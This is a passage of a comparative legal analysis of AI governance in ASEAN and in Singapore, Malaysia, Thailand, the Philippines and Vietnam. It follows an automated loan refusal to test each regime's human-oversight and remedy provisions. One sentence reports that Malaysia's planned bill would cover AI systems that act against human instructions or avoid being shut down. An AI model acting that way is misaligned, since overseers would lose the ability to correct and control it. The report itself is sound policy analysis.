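The practical part has four areas. The first is internal governance, where a company might set up an ethics board and refer its riskier systems to senior managers. Smaller companies that find a board too onerous can concentrate on the risks instead. The second is how far people should be involved in decisions. The third is operations, which covers the whole life of a system, from checking where the data came from to testing for bias and watching for a decline in accuracy after launch.

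The fourth area, communication, matters most to the applicant. The bank should consider telling her that it uses AI and how the system affects its decision. It could explain a refusal by telling her what would have changed the result, such as "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar kind of explanation a year later in the Dun & Bradstreet case, but it was interpreting a right that customers could enforce. ASEAN also considers it "reasonable" to offer human review when a fully automated decision may affect someone significantly. That is close to the fresh decision she wants, but the guide doesn't require the bank to offer it, set a deadline or give her anyone to complain to.

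Some of the ASEAN guide's advice can become binding by contract. The guide suggests that deployers write duties into their agreements with developers, such as supplying information about training data and safeguards. A bank could then sue its supplier for withholding that information, though a loan applicant normally could not.

### Choosing how much human involvement a decision needs

The method for the second area is ASEAN's most detailed guidance on human oversight. A company applies it roughly as follows.

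1. It states what the system is for, such as cutting costs or making decisions more consistent, and checks that purpose against the seven principles.
2. It asks how severe the harm could be, how likely it is and how many people it could affect.
3. It places the system on a grid with four squares, according to whether the severity and the probability of harm are high or low. Relevant factors include the effect on people's livelihoods and privacy, and how lasting and reversible the harm is.
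4. It considers whether people could obtain redress and whether human involvement is feasible. In high-speed trading, for example, nobody could approve each transaction.
5. It chooses one of three levels of human involvement, records its reasons and reviews the choice as the system changes.

The first two levels are what the early European papers call "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop", although ASEAN calls the second "human-over-the-loop". At the third level, "human-out-of-the-loop", the system decides and nobody can override it.

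If the bank applies this to its credit-scoring system, it can easily state the purpose, which is faster and more consistent lending at a lower cost. Severity is harder to assess. A refused applicant may lose a home or a business, but the bank could argue that the harm is reversible because she can apply to another lender. Probability depends on whom the bank counts. If the system wrongly refuses 2% of all applicants but 15% of migrants with no credit history, the bank can report a low probability by using the overall rate. ASEAN encourages deployers to give special consideration to vulnerable and marginalised groups, which favours using the higher figure, but the bank decides which one to use.

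| The bank's conclusion about harm | Level it would probably choose | What happens to the application |
|---|---|---|
| Severe and likely | Human-in-the-loop | A loan officer decides, using the score as advice |
| Medium risk | Human-over-the-loop | The system refuses her unless a supervising officer intervenes |
| Neither severe nor likely | Human-out-of-the-loop | The system refuses her and nobody can override it |

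The ASEAN guide does not clearly define medium risk. It classifies a system as high-risk if the severity "and/or" the probability of harm is high, and as minimal-risk if both are low. Read literally, these definitions cover every combination and leave none for medium risk. The guide also generally recommends a human in the loop for systems where both are high. A bank whose system could do severe but unlikely harm can therefore find support for either of the first two levels.

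The guide's method is unavoidably somewhat vague because it is meant for hospitals, shops and banks alike, and a conscientious bank would learn something from using it. The guide also usefully warns about automation bias, or "rubber stamping". But it lets a company decide whether it needs a loan officer, even though the company saves money by removing one. The EU legislature made that decision itself when it listed credit scoring as high-risk in the AI Act.

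### A template that stays with the company

An annex contains an "AI Risk Impact Assessment Template", which ASEAN adapted from a Singaporean self-assessment guide. Its 39 questions cover the system's purpose (four), internal governance (four), human involvement (four), operations (23) and communication (four). Beside each question are an empty box for the response and a column of suggestions. Most suggestions begin with "consider", but the entry on whether the dataset is up to date is "N.A."

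Despite its name, the template is a self-assessment in the sense used here. It is meant for developers, deployers and their own ethics committees. It has no pass mark, and nobody has to submit it to an authority or show it to an applicant. It includes a question about whether an independent team will try to reproduce the system's results. Such a check would come close to an audit, but a company can answer no and proceed.

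ASEAN advises companies to keep their completed risk assessments for audits and in case someone challenges a decision. If the applicant sued under another law and the court ordered disclosure, a record showing that the bank knew about the 15% error rate might still help her. A cautious bank might see that as a reason not to fill in the template.

### Who shaped it, and why it is voluntary

Singapore led the drafting of the guide, according to a project entry by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency (*The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*). CDOTrends' *Can AI Be Good?* reports that the guide followed several years of research and consultation with officials, technical experts and companies. ASEAN (2024) called the guide "business-friendly" in a bulletin for firms.

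The EU wanted Asian governments to go further. Reuters reported in 2023 that the EU and its member states had sent officials to at least ten Asian countries, including Singapore and the Philippines, to promote rules like the EU's, and that the response was lukewarm. European interests differed, however. When ASEAN later negotiated a digital trade agreement, the EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), which represents European multinationals in the region, asked for "business-friendly regulations".

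The argument for a voluntary guide starts from the differences among members. Heidi Mah of the consultancy BGA, quoted in CDOTrends, attributes the light touch to the region's "fragmented policies and capabilities", since some governments prefer to leave AI to the market and others to regulate it from the outset. *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, published by ERIA, a research institute that advises the region's governments, counted only six members with explicit AI strategies. A country without a strategy is unlikely to have inspectors who can examine a credit model, and a duty that nobody can check might burden only honest companies.

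The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *ASEAN Issues Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* contrasts the ASEAN guide with the EU's enforceable AI Act. The case for legislation is that a voluntary guide works only on companies that already want to behave well. A bank that gains from quick automated refusals has little reason to adopt the costlier parts of the guide, and its customers cannot tell whether it has adopted them.

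Both arguments are sound, but they concern what national governments should do. ASEAN has no legislature, so it could not have passed an AI Act even if every member had wanted one. Its realistic choices were a guide, a treaty or nothing, and the guide did not stop any member from legislating. Vietnam has since passed an AI law.

### Evidence that anyone uses it

Some members told ASEAN early on that they would use the guide as a roadmap for national policy, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. The council expected the frameworks then under way in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand to be the first test of the guide's influence. That influence is hard to measure because the guide draws on Singapore's earlier framework and on texts from UNESCO and the EU. A ministry that repeats the guide's principles may have taken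 them from one of those sources instead.

The evidence on companies comes mostly from the guide itself, which describes six organisations with AI governance measures. At Aboitiz, a Philippine conglomerate, a management committee vets all AI-related decisions. Gojek, an Indonesian ride-hailing and payments company, tests models against fixed benchmarks before launch. UCARE.AI, a Singaporean start-up, predicts hospital bills with 82% accuracy and can show which factors drove each prediction. The other three are the accounting firm EY and two Singaporean public bodies.

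These measures existed before ASEAN published the guide, so they cannot show its effect. UCARE.AI had aligned its practices with Singapore's framework. The cases also involve little conflict between the company and the person affected. Gojek's main example is a system that decides who gets a discount, and none of the cases describes a loan refusal. Companies that adopt the guide do not have to register or report, so there is no count of them.

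### The 2025 expansion and what followed

The first guide barely covered generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, beyond listing its risks and recommending further work. On 17 January 2025 ASEAN (2025) issued an expanded guide on the subject. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia describes it as a resource for policymakers, whereas the 2024 guide was mainly for companies. The new guide keeps the seven principles and recommends policies, including on safety research and AI for the public good. Adoption is again voluntary, as Juwita (2025) notes in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*.

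ASEAN now has more institutions for discussing AI. A working group on AI governance, proposed in the 2024 guide, develops the guides and deals with outside partners. These include the United States, China, the EU, Microsoft and Google, according to *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a page from IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator. ASEAN also has a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030. An ASEAN AI Safety Network followed in October 2025, and Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network* reports plans for a permanent secretariat in Malaysia. Malaysia's digital minister described the network as a way to turn shared principles into "concrete action". He listed stronger regional capabilities, ethical frameworks and a culture of transparency, none of which requires a power to inspect companies.

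### A binding agreement that mentions AI

ASEAN's members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, calls it the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. It enters into force 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027, but governments also have domestic approvals to complete. A trade official told BusinessWorld that the Philippines needs to ratify it.

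The agreement is binding, but its provisions on AI are probably among its softest. In a statement on the end of negotiations in May 2026, ASEAN (2026) listed AI as an example of an emerging technology and announced no safeguard for people. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada*, written before the signing, explains that negotiators had largely settled the AI provisions by October 2025. They could settle these early because members agreed on broad principles and cooperation, while rules on data flows and personal data, which affect existing national laws, took longer. JETRO (2025), Japan's trade promotion agency, also expected the agreement to help build expertise but not to set enforceable AI standards.

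The agreement also lets willing members start on a project while others join later, a practice known as "ASEAN Minus X". Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters that this would let countries advance without waiting for the slowest. The practice suits electronic payments, where two countries can link their systems and both gain. It is less useful for safeguards, because a government whose banks dislike human review can stay out. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada expected members to rely more on coordination and phased implementation than on formal disputes.

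Put to the seven questions, the two texts compare as follows.

| Question | ASEAN guide, 2024 | Digital Economy Framework Agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force? | None | Binding on member states once in force |
| Who is addressed? | Developers, deployers and policymakers | Member states |
| A specific act? | Many, all of them recommendations | On AI, probably only cooperation |
| Does it apply yet? | As advice, since February 2024 | No; from mid-May 2027 |
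| Who verifies? | The company itself | Probably the member governments |
| Which authority can act? | None | No regional authority over companies |
| Penalty or remedy? | None | At most a dispute between states; nothing for individuals |

A loan applicant who wants to challenge a bank's automated refusal has to rely on the law of her own country. The ASEAN guide lists six national data protection regimes that companies must already obey, in Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam. The protection they give her differs by country.

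## Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines: voluntary frameworks and pending bills

Singapore led the drafting of the ASEAN guide and takes much the same approach at home. As of December 2026, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines have no general AI statute, though Vietnam does. In the four countries without one, the loan applicant has to rely on data protection law and on what the financial regulator expects of banks.

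### Human-centric AI in Singapore's Model Framework

Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), published a voluntary AI framework in January 2019 and revised it a year later. The revised *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) is based on two principles: companies should make their AI decisions explainable, transparent and fair, and "AI solutions should be human-centric". PDPC takes the second to mean that people's interests, including their well-being and safety, should be the "primary considerations" when a company designs and uses AI.

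A bank that took this literally and put the applicant's well-being first would presumably not let a machine refuse her just to save a loan officer's time. However, the framework lets each company decide how much of it to adopt, depending on how complex its AI is and how much harm a decision could do. In the foreword, the minister describes the human-centric approach as one that "facilitates innovation and safeguards public trust", goals most banks already share.

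PDPC gives processing loan applications as a typical use of AI. A bank decides how closely a person should be involved by weighing the severity and probability of harm, a method ASEAN later adopted. PDPC's leaflet *Responsible AI made easy for organisations* (2020) reduces this to an "appropriate degree of human involvement" and advises companies to let users give feedback "if possible".

The framework gives the applicant little help in finding out what went wrong. It provides for an audit of an algorithm only when a regulator requests one as part of a forensic investigation and there is no other way to discover how the algorithm works. For everyday use, PDPC's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* is a self-assessment guide for organisations that buy AI systems and use them to serve customers. The framework does not cover legal liability.

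The framework has one modest connection to the law. Following it does not excuse a company from any statute, but PDPC says it can help the company show that it handled personal data accountably. A bank under investigation for a data breach could therefore use a completed self-assessment to help show this.

### Later frameworks and AI Verify

In May 2024 Singapore issued a voluntary version of the framework for generative AI, covering subjects such as incident reporting, outside testing and ways of tracing where content came from. In January 2026 it issued another, also voluntary, for AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps on their own. An agent might collect an applicant's documents, query a credit bureau and send the refusal. Since nobody could sensibly approve every step, the 2026 framework recommends limiting what the agent can access and requiring a person's approval at chosen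 checkpoints. The bank could require approval before the agent sends the refusal.

In 2022 the government launched AI Verify, a software toolkit that companies can use to test their claims, and in 2023 it made the toolkit open source. AI Verify covers eleven principles, including human agency and oversight, but runs technical tests only for fairness, explainability and robustness. For the others, the company answers questions about its procedures and attaches documents. The toolkit can therefore measure whether a bank's credit model treats two groups differently, but it relies on the bank's own answers and documents to assess human oversight.

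To test a credit model for fairness, a bank gives the toolkit the model and past cases with known outcomes, and chooses which groups to compare. Suppose the model wrongly rejects 5% of reliable borrowers overall but 15% of those who recently moved to the country. The toolkit would show this gap if the bank had chosen to compare newcomers with everyone else. The toolkit has no pass mark, so the bank decides whether 15% is acceptable, and the bank does not have to publish the result.

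A bank testing a credit-scoring model also has incomplete data, because it knows whether the people it lent to repaid but not whether those it refused would have. If it tests the model only on past borrowers, it leaves out many of the people a bad model harmed. This problem affects every test of credit scoring, including those the EU will require, but an inspector can at least ask how the bank dealt with it.

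Companies use AI Verify to assess their own systems. In 2025, Singapore ran a pilot for outside audits that matched companies with specialist testers. Participation was voluntary, so a lender that expected an embarrassing result could choose not to take part.

### What already binds a bank in Singapore

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act of 2012 is the applicant's best source of rights. If a bank is likely to use personal data for a decision that affects her, it must make a reasonable effort to ensure that the data are accurate and complete. With some exceptions, she can ask what data it holds about her and how it used them in the past year, and she can have errors corrected. The Personal Data Protection Commission can investigate, give orders and fine a company up to S$1 million, or 10% of its turnover in Singapore if that is higher. A person who suffers loss as a direct result of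 certain breaches can also sue.

These duties pass all seven questions, but they concern the information that goes into the score. She has a strong case if the bank recorded her monthly income as S$3,000 when it was S$5,000, but probably none if every figure was right and the model gives people like her low scores. The Act has no counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR, so she cannot insist that a person decide her application. PDPC's March 2024 guidelines on AI and personal data encourage companies to explain how their systems reach decisions, but the guidelines are advisory.

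Singapore's Parliament has passed binding rules on a few specific harms. A 2024 amendment to election law bans realistic digitally made content that shows candidates saying or doing things they did not say or do, and a social media company can be fined up to S$1 million for defying an order to remove it. The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, passed in November 2025, creates a commission that can order the removal of harmful content, and the harms it lists include abuse through fabricated images and recordings. Both laws deal with content that a victim can identify, and neither covers a biased credit score, which is much harder to notice.

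### The financial regulator's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, has gone furthest on credit decisions. On 7 October 2026 it issued guidelines on AI risk that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). The main expectations are that institutions should make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, and control the risks of AI from outside suppliers, all in proportion to the risk (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*).

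None of the guidelines' expectations apply yet. According to *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, those on management oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027. Those on system life-cycle controls, and on staff and technical capability, start a year later.

The guidelines are not law either. According to Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach*, written about the rules on cloud services, ignoring an MAS guideline on any subject is not an offence and brings no civil penalty, whereas breaching an MAS notice is a crime. But MAS considers a bank's compliance with guidelines when rating its risk, and can require the bank to fix shortcomings. It can also issue a directive, which is legally binding on the institution that receives it.

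An MAS guideline is therefore soft law, but MAS can make it binding at short notice. Suppose the bank has nobody overseeing its credit-scoring system in 2029. MAS could first ask why, then require a plan, and finally issue a binding order. The bank would break the law only if it disobeyed that order. South Korea's ministry has to go through similar steps, but a Korean software company does not need a licence from the ministry to stay in business. Because a Singaporean bank does need MAS's continued approval, its managers are unlikely to wait for an order before acting.

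Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary of the consultation draft, describes how the guidelines would apply to the bank's scoring system. The bank would list the system in an inventory of its AI, then rate its importance by its impact on people, its complexity and how heavily the bank relies on it. A system that refuses loans without a loan officer would presumably score high on impact and reliance. The firm expected credit decisions to face stricter standards on explanation, fairness, human oversight and testing than less consequential uses.

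The final MAS guidelines hold financial institutions accountable for AI that third parties develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), so the bank could not shift responsibility to the software company. This is better for the applicant than South Korea's arrangement, in which the supplier owes its main duties to the bank.

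Still, the guidelines give the loan applicant no right of her own, so she cannot use them to obtain a new decision or compensation. MAS may ask the bank how it tests for bias and whether its loan officers can overrule the score. If those questions lead the bank to correct a model that would have led it to refuse her, she may benefit without knowing it.

The industry raised little objection in principle. ASIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms and other financial companies in Asia, told MAS that it strongly supported the aim of promoting responsible AI while protecting consumers and financial stability. A group of 24 banks, insurers and other firms had also helped MAS produce a practical handbook, published in March 2026. That cooperation makes large banks more likely to follow the guidelines, though it may also reflect how much freedom the guidelines leave them.

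### Malaysia: a bill still in drafting

Malaysia's science ministry published voluntary national guidelines on AI governance and ethics in September 2024. The last of their seven principles is the "pursuit of human benefit and happiness", and the others include fairness, transparency and accountability.

Malaysia's government plans an AI Governance Bill but has not yet put it before Parliament. In September 2026, Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo expected to table it that quarter or by the end of March 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). By October he was speaking of early 2027. Both houses would then have to pass the bill and the king assent to it, and companies would probably have time to prepare before it took effect.

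The contents of Malaysia's bill are known mainly from the minister's statements. The bill would cover both developers and deployers, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026), so it could apply to both a company that makes credit-scoring software and a bank that uses it. High-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). If the final text lists credit scoring as high-risk and requires a person to review refusals, it would help a rejected loan applicant much more than a general duty of "oversight" would.

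Gobind also wants people or organisations to answer for any harm AI causes, as Awani's *Manusia, organisasi bertanggungjawab urus risiko sistem AI* (2026) reported in June. In October he added a more literal kind of human control, as the bill would address systems that act against human instructions or avoid being shut down, according to Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*.

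Developers of chatbots for children would also have to carry out regular risk assessments and filter harmful content, according to The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026). On 24 November Gobind told Parliament that the bill would create a system for reporting AI incidents, which the government could use to identify patterns of risk and improve safeguards. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) also reports plans for compulsory responses in high-risk areas and mentions children who become emotionally dependent on AI companions. A planned AI safety institute would research and test systems and develop standards.

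Incident reporting works better for a chatbot that encourages self-harm than for a refused loan. A bank would hardly regard one refusal as an incident, and might not notice that it had wrongly refused thousands of people. The audit and record-keeping clauses, and the penalties for ignoring them, will matter more in such cases. Nobody can judge how enforceable the bill would be until the government publishes those clauses.

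In the meantime, the applicant can use Malaysia's data protection law to see and correct her data, but it does not give her a general right to have a person reconsider an automated refusal. Amendments passed in 2024 raised the maximum fine for breaching the law's principles to 1 million ringgit.

### Thailand: leaving the high-risk list to sector regulators

Thailand's cabinet endorsed AI ethics guidelines in 2021 that call for respect for human dignity and rights. The national AI strategy for 2022 to 2027 also includes ethics and regulation among its aims, but neither document binds private companies.

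The Thai government first worked on two separate texts, a decree to regulate businesses that use AI and a bill to promote innovation. In May and June 2025 the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), which promotes and oversees digital services, consulted the public on draft principles that combined the two aims. The draft is not law, and its progress since then is harder to establish than that of Malaysia's bill, for which the minister has repeatedly given dates.

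Under the 2025 draft, each sector's regulator would draw up its own list of high-risk systems, whereas the EU's AI Act sets out the list in the statute. Providers of listed systems would have to manage risks and report serious incidents, and foreign providers would need a local representative. Deployers would have to arrange human oversight, keep logs and inform the people affected. Authorities could order a company to stop using a system. The scale of any fines was less settled.

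The statute's effect on the loan applicant would depend almost entirely on the Bank of Thailand. If it listed credit scoring, her bank would have to tell her about the system and put someone in charge of it. Otherwise, the statute would add little to her case. One advantage of this design is that the central bank knows how lenders work. But it also has to keep them profitable, so it may be slow to impose costs on them.

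People in Thailand can already rely on the Personal Data Protection Act, which has been in full force since June 2022. It allows administrative fines of up to 5 million baht, and courts can award damages of up to twice the actual loss on top of compensation. Like Singapore's Act of the same name, it has no direct equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR.

### The Philippines: several bills and an older right to know

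The Philippine trade department's AI roadmap, first issued in 2021 and revised in 2024, is mainly a plan for industry and research, although the revision covers ethics more fully. Officials often speak of human-centred AI. Legislators have introduced many AI bills, including one with an "AI bill of rights", but those still pending lapsed when the previous Congress ended in June 2025.

Philippine Senator Pia Cayetano introduced Senate Bill 25 in mid-2025. The bill, one of the main AI proposals in the current Congress, would regulate the development and use of AI, create a national AI commission and set penalties. Both chambers have competing bills, and committees commonly merge such proposals, so the clauses on oversight and penalties could change considerably. The bill creates no legal duties yet, because both chambers would still have to approve the same text before it went to the president.

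The applicant has a right in the Philippines that she lacks in Singapore. Under the Data Privacy Act of 2012, she can demand information about automated processes if her data are likely to be the sole basis for a decision that significantly affects her. She can therefore get an answer to her first question, whether a machine scored her, at least when no person took part in the decision. In December 2024 the National Privacy Commission issued an advisory on how the Act applies to AI, which calls for meaningful human intervention and ways to contest automated decisions. Because the advisory interprets duties in a binding statute, a bank that ignores it takes some risk. The commission can fine companies, but a large bank can tolerate that risk because fines are capped at 5 million pesos (under $100,000) for a single act.

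### Do sector rules protect people sooner?

Put to the seven questions, the main AI text in each country compares as follows.

| Question | Singapore: MAS guidelines | Malaysia: AI Governance Bill | Thailand: 2025 draft | Philippines: Senate Bill 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force? | None; MAS can follow up with binding orders | None | None | None |
| Who is addressed? | Financial institutions | Developers and deployers | Providers and deployers | Those who develop or use AI |
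| A specific act? | Many, as expectations | Planned, including testing and incident reports | Planned, including oversight and logs | Planned, but open to change |
| Does it apply yet? | No; from October 2027 and October 2028 | No | No | No |
| Who verifies? | The institution, then MAS | Not settled | Sector regulators | A proposed commission |
| Which authority can act? | MAS | Not settled | Sector regulators, with ETDA | A proposed commission |
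| Penalty or remedy? | No fine for ignoring them; possible orders | Not settled | Orders to stop; fines not settled | Penalties, if Congress keeps them |

Defenders of Singapore's approach can argue that it helps people while legislatures are still drafting laws. PDPC published its framework in 2019 and revised it within a year. Companies could test credit models with AI Verify before the EU had adopted its AI Act. Banking supervisors already have inspectors, access to documents and some understanding of credit models, whereas a new AI commission would have to acquire all three.

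The claim about speed is weaker for the more demanding rules. Singapore's banks have had voluntary principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency since 2018, so the approach did produce guidance sooner. But the EU's duties on credit scoring are due to apply in December 2027, between the two dates MAS has set. By the time MAS expects banks to have full controls over a system's life cycle, European banks should have been under those binding duties for ten months, unless the EU postpones them again.

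The other weakness of voluntary testing is its limited reach. Companies that volunteer are probably more careful than average, so their good results are weak evidence about the rest. MAS can put pressure on a bank, but not on a landlord who scores tenants or an employer who screens job applications automatically. Data protection law covers many of those cases, but in Singapore it would not require the landlord to have a person reconsider a refusal.

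A general statute would reach the landlord only if it gave some authority the staff to inspect him. Malaysia and Thailand are trying to combine the two approaches. Gobind told Parliament that the mechanisms in Malaysia's bill would work through existing sectoral channels, and Thailand's draft relies on sector regulators from the start. That should suit banks and hospitals, which already have experienced supervisors. The drafters would still have to decide which authority is responsible for landlords.

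## Vietnam: a human-centred principle carried into a statute

Vietnam has a general AI statute in force, which Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines still lack. The National Assembly of Vietnam passed the *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It replaced the AI chapter of a law on the digital technology industry that the Assembly had adopted earlier in 2025.

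Article 4 sets out the law's principles, and the first is "Placing humans at the center". Another English translation renders this as "human-centric". Under the second principle, AI serves people and "does not replace human authority and responsibility", and people must remain able to control and intervene in "all decisions and behaviors of AI systems".

The word "all" makes this principle much wider than the EU's oversight duty, which covers only high-risk systems. Taken literally, it would apply to a spam filter. But Article 4 doesn't specify who must keep people in control, so nobody can breach that article alone. Later articles impose the duties, and most of those duties cover far fewer systems.

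### From Article 4 to named duties

Article 7 comes closest to enforcing the principle generally. It prohibits "obstructing, disabling, or falsifying mechanisms for human supervision, intervention, and control", and it applies to anyone involved in AI in Vietnam. A bank manager who removed the override button from loan officers' screens could violate it, even if the software company designed the button properly. But the ban covers only mechanisms "prescribed in this Law", so another article must first require the button.

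Article 14 does so for high-risk systems. The provider, the software company in the loan example, must design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene. The deployer, here the bank, must keep this possible while the system is in use. The provider must also manage risks and the quality of its data, keep technical documents and logs, and explain the system's purpose and workings to the authorities. The bank must use the system only for its intended purpose, monitor it and answer to the authorities for how it runs. These duties resemble those in Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act, though the Vietnamese text has less detail on who should oversee the system and what training they need.

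All of this depends on classification, which Article 10 leaves to the provider. A high-risk system is one that could significantly damage life, health, people's rights and interests, or the interests and security of the state. A medium-risk system could mislead or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or something it produced. Everything else is low-risk. The provider of a high- or medium-risk system must compile a dossier and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before launch. A deployer can rely on the provider's classification, but a deployer that modifies the system in a way that raises the risk must work with the provider to reclassify it.

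The government set out the procedure in Decree 142, signed on 30 April 2026 and in force from the next day. The decree has 46 articles, according to VCI Legal's *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (2026). Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) describes notification as a self-declaration, after which an online portal automatically returns an identification code and a confirmation. The code confirms that the ministry has received the form and is not evidence that it has examined the system. The ministry also offers a classification tool, but the law firm Viet An Law notes that companies need not use it and using it does not start an approval procedure. A company that classifies its system wrongly is legally liable.

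A high-risk system must also pass a conformity assessment under Article 13 before it goes into service, and again after any significant change. The assessment confirms that the system meets the requirements of Article 14. An outside body must assess some systems. For the rest, the provider may do the assessment itself or hire an outside body.

After launch, the state becomes responsible for checking AI systems. Officials are to inspect high-risk systems periodically and whenever they see signs of a violation. Medium-risk systems are monitored through reports, sample tests or assessments by independent organisations, while low-risk ones are checked only after an incident or complaint, or when officials have a safety concern. Article 28 requires companies to hand over technical documents, logs and training data during an inspection. If inspectors find that a provider's declaration was dishonest,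 they can demand a new classification or suspend the system.

Article 28 also requires the authorities to publish their conclusions and any penalties, within the limits of other laws. Japan's government, by contrast, has not named the companies that refused to cooperate with it.

Tilleke & Gibbins report that providers and deployers must file a preliminary report on a serious incident within 72 hours in urgent cases and within five working days in others, followed by a fuller report within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths, major damage to property and "serious infringements of rights and interests". A bank that wrongly refused thousands of migrants might therefore have to report it, though the bank might not discover the error.

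### The same law encourages ethics and commands oversight

The statute also provides for soft law. Under Article 26, the Minister of Science and Technology issues a National AI Ethics Framework on safety, respect for human rights, human happiness and social responsibility. The government planned to produce it in 2026, according to VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund*. The state "encourages" organisations and individuals to apply the framework, but a company can ignore it without breaking the law, as with Singapore's Model Framework.

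Articles 14 and 26 cover much the same values, and under both, developers should keep people safe and be open about what their systems do. Only Article 14 sets out what a provider or deployer "shall" do about those values, and only for high-risk systems. The framework is meant to shape technical standards and sector guidelines, so parts of it may become binding later, as parts of the EU's ethics guidelines did.

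The framework has more force for public bodies, which Article 27 makes responsible for complying with it when they use AI in administration or public services. Officials must review an AI system's output and remain responsible for the decision. An agency that runs a system that is high-risk or significantly affects human rights, social justice or the public interest must write an impact assessment covering the risks, the controls and the means of human intervention. It must publish the assessment, except for state secrets, trade secrets and personal data.

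This is the only impact assessment that the law requires, and it does not apply to private banks. Article 27 does not specify when the agency must write it. A February 2026 draft of the implementing decree would have required agencies to write it in advance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning public procurement access* (2026). The timing matters because an agency that has already bought and installed a system has an incentive to conclude that it is safe.

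### The 46 high-risk systems

The law had no list of high-risk systems for its first five months. The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), signed on 30 June and in effect since 15 August, names 46 systems in six sectors and assigns each a form of conformity assessment.

| Sector | Systems listed | Need outside certification | Provider may self-assess |
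|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ethnic and religious affairs | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Healthcare | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Banking | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Court proceedings | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Transport | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| **Total** | **46** | **6** | **40** |

Four of the six systems that need outside certification would help the state manage ethnic and religious affairs. One makes the final decision on who benefits from policies for ethnic groups, and another cuts off benefits on suspicion of fraud. A third allocates public money, and the fourth infers people's ethnicity or religion so that officials can apply administrative measures to them. The other two are a surgical robot that treats patients without a health professional confirming each adjustment, and a system for large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases.

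Providers may assess all their own transport systems, including software that flies an aircraft through an emergency without the pilot's confirmation. This self-assessment is unlikely to be the only check on aircraft software, because aviation authorities normally certify aircraft under separate rules. No similar outside check explains why a company in education may assess its own system for monitoring pupils' faces and emotions.

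The list omits software that sifts job applications, sets insurance premiums or scores tenants, all of which can seriously affect people. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that only listed systems carry the stricter duties. An employer whose software rejects every applicant over 50 therefore has no duty under Article 14 to let a person intervene, despite Article 4's promise about "all decisions". Decree 142 also exempts some systems for internal use, office support and back-end processing, among others.

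Even listed systems count as high-risk only under set conditions. For about thirty of the 46, one condition is that no person reviews, approves or confirms what the system does. An airport system that assigns aircraft to gates is high-risk if it acts alone, but not if a member of staff approves each assignment. Companies therefore have a clear reason to involve a person, since doing so avoids the assessment, the paperwork and much of the liability. They have the same incentive to hire someone who approves every decision without checking it.

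Systems in use before the decision took effect have until 2027 to comply.

| When the system went into operation | Must comply before |
|---|---|
| Before 15 August 2026, in healthcare, education or finance | 1 September 2027 |
| Before 15 August 2026, in the other listed sectors | 1 March 2027 |
| Within six months after 15 August 2026, in any listed sector | 1 March 2027 |
| Later | Launch |

Oddly, a bank that launched its credit system in July 2026 has until September 2027 to comply, while a competitor that launched in October must comply six months sooner. Vietnam requires older systems to comply eventually, whereas the EU exempts most privately used older systems indefinitely unless their design changes significantly. Until the deadlines, Vietnamese authorities can suspend a listed system they judge to pose a risk of serious damage.

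### A loan refusal in Hanoi

Suppose the woman from the loan example applies to a bank in Hanoi, whose system refuses her. The refusal engages the stricter duties only if the system meets three conditions in the banking part of the list:

1. The system makes the final decision to approve or reject credit.
2. The bank uses that decision directly to grant credit or pay out a loan, without independent approval by a credit officer.
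3. The loan reaches a threshold that the State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank, prescribes.

The third condition excludes small loans. This may be sensible for a central bank worried about large losses, but people with little money tend to ask for small loans, and a refusal can hurt them most.

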